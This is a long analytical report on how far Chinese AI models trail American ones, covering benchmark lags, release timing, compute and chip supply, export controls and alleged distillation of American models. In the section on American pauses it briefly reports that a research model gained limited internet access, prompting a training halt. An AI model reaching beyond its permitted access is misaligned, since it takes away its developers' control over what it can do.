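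Mowshowitz replies that open-weight models do best on narrow and fairly easy coding tasks, and that longer tasks matter more for automating AI research. The evidence on long tasks is mixed. On SWE Marathon, which tests long programming projects, K3 scored 42, ahead of Sol at 39 and Fable 5 at 35. On PostTrain Bench, in which one model trains another, K3 scored 36.6, between Fable 5 at 41.4 and Sol at 34.6. Moonshot reported these figures itself, but they don't suggest that K3 can manage only short tasks. But K3 fell well short of the leading American models in the two governments' test, a simulated attack on a company network.

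The reply is therefore quite strong for the market in coding assistants and for part of AI research. It is weak for military or security uses, where K3's shortfall in hacking mattered directly, and for research that depends on hard reasoning. It also narrows the claim from general capability to programming. It is more plausible that a Chinese model will match the best American one at programming by the end of 2027 than that it will match it in general, so a correct forecast about programming should not count as a correct forecast about general capability.

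### Released and unreleased models

Nearly all measurements of the lag use release dates, but a developer has a model before it releases it. Suppose an American developer finishes a model on day A and releases it after a delay of u days. A Chinese developer finishes an equally capable one on day B and releases it after c days. The true lag is B − A. The public lag is

(B + c) − (A + u) = (B − A) + c − u

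or, in words,

public lag = true lag + Chinese release delay − American release delay

The public lag is correct only if both countries wait equally long.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how long the delay before an American model's general release can be. Anthropic's staff reportedly had the model on 24 February 2026. The company announced it 42 days later, on 7 April, but did not release it generally. The first model of that strength on general sale was Fable 5 in June, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimates an ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview, against 160 for Fable 5 at the time.

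This matters a great deal for the shortest estimates of the gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so the lower estimate of its lag counts from Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview would also have beaten K3 on that index, which seems likely, one could count from an earlier date:

| Starting date | Days before K3's launch | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 goes on sale (9 June) | 37 | 1.2 months |
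| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | 100 | 3.3 months |
| Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview (24 February) | 142 | 4.7 months |

The last figure is probably too high. As scaling01 points out, the version that staff used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced. Moonshot also had K3 for some time before launch, since an early version was already writing kernels. If K3 was ready three weeks before its release, the true lag would be about four months, which is still more than three times the figure based on the date Fable 5 went on sale.

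American developers probably wait longer to release their models. scaling01 believes that their more thorough safety testing could add about a month. The White House also runs a voluntary 30-day review of new models, and Moonshot did not submit K3 to it. DeepSeek was in a particular hurry to release R1 in January 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the R1 paper listed flaws DeepSeek had not had time to fix, which it fixed in a new version in May. R1 was therefore close to the American frontier partly because DeepSeek released it early.

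Holding models back does not always shorten the measured lag, however. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if those models had been on sale. Their release would have kept K3 further from the top of the rankings. But K3's lag on the ECI depends on the American models nearest to it, which OpenAI had released in February and March, so withholding stronger models in July could not change it. An American delay affects the backward-looking gap only when a Chinese model reaches the level of the delayed model, which may be many months later. It affects the gap in points immediately, because the best public American score stops rising while Chinese scores keep rising.

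### The American pauses of autumn 2026

American developers slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it and again before release.

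Anthropic went further in some respects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

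A release pause increases the American delay in the formula, which shortens the public lag but not the true lag. A training pause delays the American model itself, which shortens the true lag as well. The 14-day wait could also shorten the true lag slightly if it slows work on later models.

The effect on the true lag is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and it can use their results in the delayed model. On this estimate, the pause would hardly change how far ahead American developers are, even if customers had to wait six weeks longer for the model.

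The public effect could be larger. The best Chinese ECI score has been rising by about one point a month, so if the best public American score did not rise for three months, the gap would narrow by about three points with no change in China's rate of progress. Such a pause is unlikely, because OpenAI and Google can still release models while Anthropic waits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, weeks after it resumed training its most capable models. If the gap does narrow in early 2027 but new Chinese models stay on the Chinese trend line, that would suggest American delays rather than faster Chinese progress, which would put the models above the line.

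## Whether Chinese labs have enough computing power

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only five or six months on the ECI. Either computing power matters less than one would expect from that ratio, or shortages take a long time to affect models. Which explanation is right matters for 2027 because a new American rule threatens access to the rented foreign chips that Moonshot reportedly relied on for Kimi K3.

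### Shares, spending and training runs

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The method, explained in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. By this measure, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In May 2025 Epoch AI had put China's share at 15%. The difference doesn't show that China's share has fallen, because the older figure came from a list of known computing clusters and the newer one from customs and production data.

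These shares count chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents does not count as Chinese. The American total also includes many chips that the leading labs don't use, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

The difference in spending is even larger. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures quoted in *US vs China*. These figures leave out state funding, so the true ratio is probably smaller than 23 to 1. Chinese labs also have less income to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

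Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some leading models, with their ECI scores as of May 2026.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
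| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Epoch AI gives no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6, so the comparison stops in January 2026. Until then, models differed far more in compute than in capability. Kimi K2.5, released nearly six months after GPT-5, used about an eleventh as much compute and scored less than two points lower. It scored slightly above Grok 4 with little more than 1% of the compute, if the estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right. It also scored 22 points above GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute, which shows how much training methods improved in three years.

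China's largest data centres could handle bigger runs than these. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieved 30% of that speed, the whole site could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in three days and GPT-5's in a month. Grok 4's would take eight months, compared with about 17 days at Colossus 2. So China has enough chips for a large training run, but not for many at once, and a lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve its users.

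### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. That is a quarter of the number Nvidia will make, but the Ascend chips are much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Alibaba, also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

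One reason for the weakness is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold advantage to last until 2030. Huawei can put more silicon into each chip to compensate, but so can Nvidia. Judging by their specifications, Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027.

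The tighter limit at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled over 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how few chips use Chinese HBM:

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
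|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips have no HBM. They work well for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but less well for generating the answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

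CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei, claiming that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That seems too pessimistic, since on Epoch AI's figures a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, although even that is far beyond what Huawei can achieve.

Huawei is more competitive in connecting chips. Nvidia's fastest network links 72 chips in a rack, while Huawei's newest system, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system because their experts can run on different chips. But data moves more slowly between distant chips, so the benefit depends on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete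 a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the main evidence that this problem is shrinking. The company says it trained the model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train new ones. Chinese customers want more AI chips than Huawei can make, so the company has shelved its plans to sell them abroad, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

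### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

The United States and China have both restricted China's legal imports of AI chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American controls, and China bought almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports. During this pause, Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing power on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

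American policy then loosened. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, changed how it reviews licence applications in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia prepared to export the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. CFR calculated that, in a scenario where China received three million H200s, they would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In April, however, Epoch AI was uncertain how much the looser policy would increase legal shipments.

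Smuggling has probably brought more chips into China than the legal H20 trade did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100e that prosecutors or journalists have reported as diverted or missing, and adjusts for doubtful allegations and undetected cases to get 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales to get 700,000. The results are fairly close, but both methods involve a lot of guessing. For example, Epoch AI puts the share of diverted chips that anyone has detected at between 10% and 80%.

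Customs records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. This gives them access to about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it was made in October, before the new American rule.

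Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's own computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Another million H100e in rented chips would increase that by half. The rented chips would probably increase China's training capacity by more than that, because they can include Nvidia's newest models and come in large, well-connected clusters. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3.

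### Electricity

China's clear advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge expansion of China's power supply, including a floating wind platform as tall as a 73-storey building. Cheap and plentiful power lets China use chips that an American operator might reject for using too much electricity. The Horinger site has 170 megawatts for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent.

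But electricity can't replace chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power supply to double by early 2028, to 351 megawatts, but its computing power to grow by only about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100e. China's advantage in electricity would matter more if chips became plentiful there, or if American companies had chips they could not power. For 2027, the advantage mainly means that China could quickly use a sudden supply of chips.

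### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, American export controls generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not import. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to prevent this workaround, and the rule took effect four days later.

The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies such a centre with advanced chips now needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

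A frontier lab needs far more than 750 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, as assumed earlier, that many would take about ten months to repeat Kimi K2.5's training. A lab could try to rent 750 chips in each of many places, but the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unit. The rule also applies when a data centre starts using chips it already has for a Chinese customer.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. This may reduce smuggling as well as renting, since much of the suspected smuggling went through South-East Asia.

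The rule's effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it can find out who uses a data centre. Companies can comment until 19 January. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises them to consider commenting on the threshold, and regards some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals as contestable. Operators already seem to be preparing for fewer Chinese customers. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients instead, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November.

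The best evidence of what Chinese labs expect is a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with the matter said Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could grow to twelve or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late, partly because of American safeguards against distillation, and the new rule could push its launch into early 2027 or later.

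If a model planned for January came out unchanged in July, its lag would be six months longer. The extra lag might be shorter, because Moonshot could use some of that time to improve the model. Other Chinese labs might also release something better in the meantime, unless the same rule delayed them. The report describes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows for licences and small rentals. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate the harm if it wanted the rule changed, or to understate it to reassure investors.

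### From computing power to months

A simple calculation shows how long a lag one would expect from a shortage of chips. Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold each year, and the follower always has 1/r as much. The follower then has as much compute as the leader had L years earlier, where

gᴸ = r, so L = ln r / ln g

If the leader has ten times as much compute (r = 10) and it grows fourfold a year (g = 4), the lag is 2.30 / 1.39, or 1.7 years. Other values give:

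| Leader's advantage (r) | Lag if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Lag if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 20 months |
| 30 | 45 months | 29 months |

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs can grow faster than that only while leading labs take a rising share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. If the growth of training runs slowed, the same advantage in chips would mean a longer lead in time.

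All of these lags are much longer than the roughly five months by which Kimi K3 trailed on the ECI. The calculation assumes that capability depends only on compute, so the difference must come from factors it leaves out.

Better training methods explain part of it. Suppose they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year, and both countries adopt them at once. The leader's effective compute then grows by g × a, and

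L = ln r / ln (g × a)

Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out about a year earlier. With a = 2.5 and g = 4, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of one year instead of 20 months. A fixed disadvantage in chips means a shorter lag when the whole field advances faster, even if the follower is no more efficient than the leader.

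Chinese labs need another advantage worth a factor of about 3.8 to get from twelve months to five. They could be more efficient than American labs, save compute by imitating designs that have already worked, and distil American models to replace some of the training.

Chinese labs may also put a larger share of their computing power into training. Suppose American labs spend 20% of theirs on training new models and Chinese labs spend 60%, with the rest going to users and experiments. A tenfold disadvantage overall would then be a 3.3-fold disadvantage in training, and the lag would fall from twelve months to about six. These percentages are invented, but they show that how labs divide their computing power could alone account for most of the difference.

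Having fewer customers probably no longer leaves Chinese labs with a much larger share of their chips for research. The leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and China has about a seventh of American computing power, so Chinese labs may have somewhat fewer paying customers per chip. But they charge less, so each dollar of revenue takes more computing. Moonshot also had to turn away new subscribers three days after it announced K3, which suggests it had few chips to spare. As Chinese labs gain users, they will have to divide their chips between customers and research more as American labs do, and any advantage from having fewer customers will shrink.

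According to the formula, the lag stays the same if the ratio of compute does. For the lag to disappear by the end of 2027, Chinese labs would need either about as many training chips as American labs, which nobody forecasts, or enough of an efficiency advantage to make up the whole difference.

### Do the controls work slowly, or do they backfire?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls take time to work. The United States first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use stockpiles, weaker legal chips, smuggled chips and foreign data centres. These supplies are now under pressure, with foreign HBM running out two years after controls on it began and a February deadline for rented chips. In the supporters' view, the lag stayed short until 2026 because Chinese labs still had American technology, and the shortage will appear only in the models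 they train from now on. McGuire told CFR that China was becoming more reliant on American technology, since even K3's open weights need powerful chips to run, and American firms supply nearly all of them.

Critics argue that chip scarcity has made Chinese labs more efficient and given them a reason to help Huawei. Both points have some merit. Huawei's output nearly doubled in a year, and Epoch AI describes how Chinese labs could help improve its chips by finding faults and sharing details of their models, much as American labs have helped Nvidia. But Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. It's also hard to know how efficient they would have become with more chips, since every lab has reason to cut costs. The critics' case seems stronger on training methods than on domestic chips, which are still few and partly made abroad.

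Both arguments can be true, because efficiency can keep the lag short while the controls make it longer than it would otherwise be. The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing the rented chips. If they are a third of what Chinese companies use, losing them all would multiply r by 1.5. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, this adds ln 1.5 / ln 10 = 0.18 years, or about two months, to the lag.

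Two months is far less than the delay that Moonshot reportedly fears. The estimate spreads the loss over all Chinese developers, but Moonshot relies heavily on foreign chips, and the loss would affect training more than other uses. Companies with large data centres in China, such as Alibaba, might barely be affected. A total loss of access would therefore hurt Moonshot, China's current leader, the most, and might set the country as a whole back by a few months.

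### What supply could change in 2027

Chinese memory production is growing fast. Epoch AI uses estimates in which CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, raises its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a month at the end of 2027. But a finished chip takes about five months from the start of memory production, so HBM that CXMT starts after July 2027 will not reach finished chips until 2028. Huawei must also replace the foreign memory that went into about a third of this year's Ascend chips. Domestic chips could therefore help Chinese labs serve their users in 2027 and free some Nvidia chips for training, but they are unlikely to change the ratio of computing power between the two countries much.

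American policy could change Chinese labs' access to computing power faster. A complete cut-off would take away the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese companies might otherwise be renting by the end of 2027, which is more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Licences for a few million H200s would make up for the whole loss, and more smuggling could make up for some of it. But developers need months to install chips, train a model and test it, so a large delivery in autumn 2027 would probably come too late for any model released that year, while a cut-off in February would come early enough to delay several.

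## How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Chinese labs trail American ones by less than their shortage of chips would suggest. Distillation, or training on an American model's answers, may explain part of the difference, because it costs much less than developing the same skills from scratch. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. Few people doubt that it helps, but they disagree about how much. The size of the benefit affects how far Chinese models would fall behind if American companies managed to stop the practice, and how long an American lead would last if American labs slowed down.

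### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to reproduce all of a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with 90% for Canberra and 7% for Sydney, the student learns both numbers, and so learns that Sydney is a plausible wrong answer. But someone who uses a closed model through an app or an API normally gets only the text, in this case "Canberra".

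Let p(x) be the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) the student's, and y the token that the teacher actually wrote. Training reduces one of these two quantities:

with full probabilities: −Σ p(x) log q(x)

with text only: −log q(y)

If the teacher answers the same question many times, the average of the second quantity approaches the first. The student can therefore get the same information from text, but it needs many more answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that training on text alone isn't strictly distillation, but nearly everyone now calls it that.

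A stronger model can also act as a judge. The student writes several answers, the judge scores them, and the student learns to write answers like the highest-scoring ones. Judging an answer is often easier than writing it, so the student might learn to do things that the judge cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek of using Claude both as a judge and to produce examples of reasoning.

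### Why copying helps a follower more than a challenger

DeepSeek provided a useful test in January 2025 by training several smaller Qwen2.5 models on examples from R1. It used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or around 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives the results Epoch AI cites. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
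|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation seems to transfer problem-solving methods more easily than knowledge. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are similarly weak at recalling facts. A Chinese flagship model can store much more knowledge than these students could, and Kimi K3 may even be larger than the models it allegedly learned from.

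No student in the table beat its teacher on any of the three tests. A student that only imitates would stay behind because it cannot copy an answer the teacher is unable to give. It also has to wait until the teacher is available, then needs time to collect answers and train on them while the leader continues to improve. If the leader keeps its best model private, the student must learn from a weaker one. Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 in 2024 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Gradient Flow argues that over-reliance on it limits how capable a Chinese model can become.

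The limit is not absolute, because developers can combine several teacher models, discard wrong answers and then train the student model further on its own attempts. Lambert argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a lab that distils still has to build training tasks and run that training itself. If it does this well, its model could surpass the teacher, but the final gains would come from the lab's own research.

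### The allegations

In its first large disclosure, on 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its ban on use in China. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of similar conduct. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the dates of that campaign as 22 April to 5 June, which works out at about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic published a third disclosure, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on 10 September.

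In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, added up the first two disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The total was "at least 44.8 million" exchanges, made up of the 16 million from February and the 28.8 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The table lists the companies separately and adds the September figure for Moonshot from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure that Lambert suggested for MiniMax.

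| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Disclosure | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | June 2026 | 288 billion |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | September 2026 | 230 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 | 130 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 | 1.5 billion |

The total is about 65 million exchanges if Moonshot's September figure includes its February figure, and about 68 million if it doesn't. For three of the four companies, the tokens in these exchanges far exceed the 4 billion that DeepSeek needed to train its Qwen student models. DeepSeek itself allegedly collected less than that, so the exchanges probably matter much less to its models, unless they were unusually long or valuable.

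Only Anthropic has counted these exchanges, and SCSP treats the numbers as unverified allegations. Anthropic said it had linked each of the February campaigns to a particular lab with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same users. It can observe what people ask Claude, but usually not what they do with the answers. MiniMax is a partial exception, because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so could compare the timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

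In September, OpenAI also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, which it normally hides. The accused firms have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, and neither did Moonshot when Reuters asked about distillation in November.

Reuters found evidence that doesn't come from the American companies by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 17 November 2026). In a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training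 material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team that included Meituan researchers used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

These papers show that Chinese developers openly train on American models' output. They are much weaker evidence about China's flagship models, since the projects were small and often used American models that were no longer the best. In its documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

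Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not illegal. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific.

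### How large the effect is

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing power needed severalfold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. The evidence is thin. The savings in DeepSeek's experiment were enormous on MATH but much smaller on GPQA. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. That result may reflect how voters judge models more than how well distillation works, because the same win rate separated the best American and Chinese models on Arena in March 2026.

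The lag formula for computing power turns such savings into months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lab that needs only 1/s as much compute shortens its lag by

12 × log₁₀(s) months

A twofold saving is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress, a threefold one to 5.7 months and a fivefold one to 8.4 months. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated the American lead with and without distillation, and his figures imply that distillation shortens it by six to nine months, equivalent to a saving of 3.2 to 5.6 times. That fits Epoch AI's estimate, although Anthropic has an interest in a high figure.

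A saving of 3.8 times is probably still too high. It would by itself explain why Kimi K3 trailed by five months instead of twelve, but Chinese labs also have other ways to make up for scarce chips. An effect of two to five months seems more plausible, though nobody has measured it directly.

The timing of Chinese gains gives mixed evidence. On the ECI, the best Chinese score rose by 0.8 points a month from the end of September 2025 to late January 2026, and by 1.6 points a month from then until Kimi K3's release in July. The faster period overlaps with the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in June and September. But Moonshot also built a much larger model and reportedly trained it on rented foreign chips, which could also explain the faster rise.

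Alibaba is a better case because its alleged campaign has exact dates. It released Qwen3.7-Max during the campaign and Qwen3.8-Max about two months after it ended. The ECI score rose from 153.6 to 156.4 between the two models, a little over one point a month, which is roughly the usual Chinese pace. There is no sign here of a dramatic gain from the alleged 28.8 million exchanges, but the scores are too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

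The number of alleged exchanges is also a poor guide to which companies do well. MiniMax was accused of far more than DeepSeek, yet it set none of the nine Chinese records on the ECI between September 2025 and July 2026. Z.ai, which American labs have also accused of distillation, set one, but Anthropic's February and June disclosures gave no number of exchanges for Z.ai. SCSP points out more broadly that a shrinking gap does not show what caused it.

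*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Amazon has plenty of chips, so chips alone don't bring a developer close to the frontier. The comparison doesn't show whether Moonshot, which develops Kimi, did better than Amazon because it distilled from better models or because it had better researchers.

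People close to the dispute are just as divided. An American official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In September, Lambert discussed the question with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Lambert's main takeaway from the whole conversation was how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

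### Original Chinese work, and borrowing in the other direction

DeepSeek is the best evidence that Chinese labs do more than copy. When a model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far in the chip's memory, and this record becomes very large for long texts. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs, so one chip can serve more users or handle longer texts. This is especially valuable to companies short of memory.

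DeepSeek also invented group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a cheaper kind of reinforcement learning. Older methods often train a second model to estimate how well the first one should do on each problem. GRPO instead has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer's reward r with the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes answers like the two right ones more likely. This requires no second model, and it requires no teacher if a program can check the answers.

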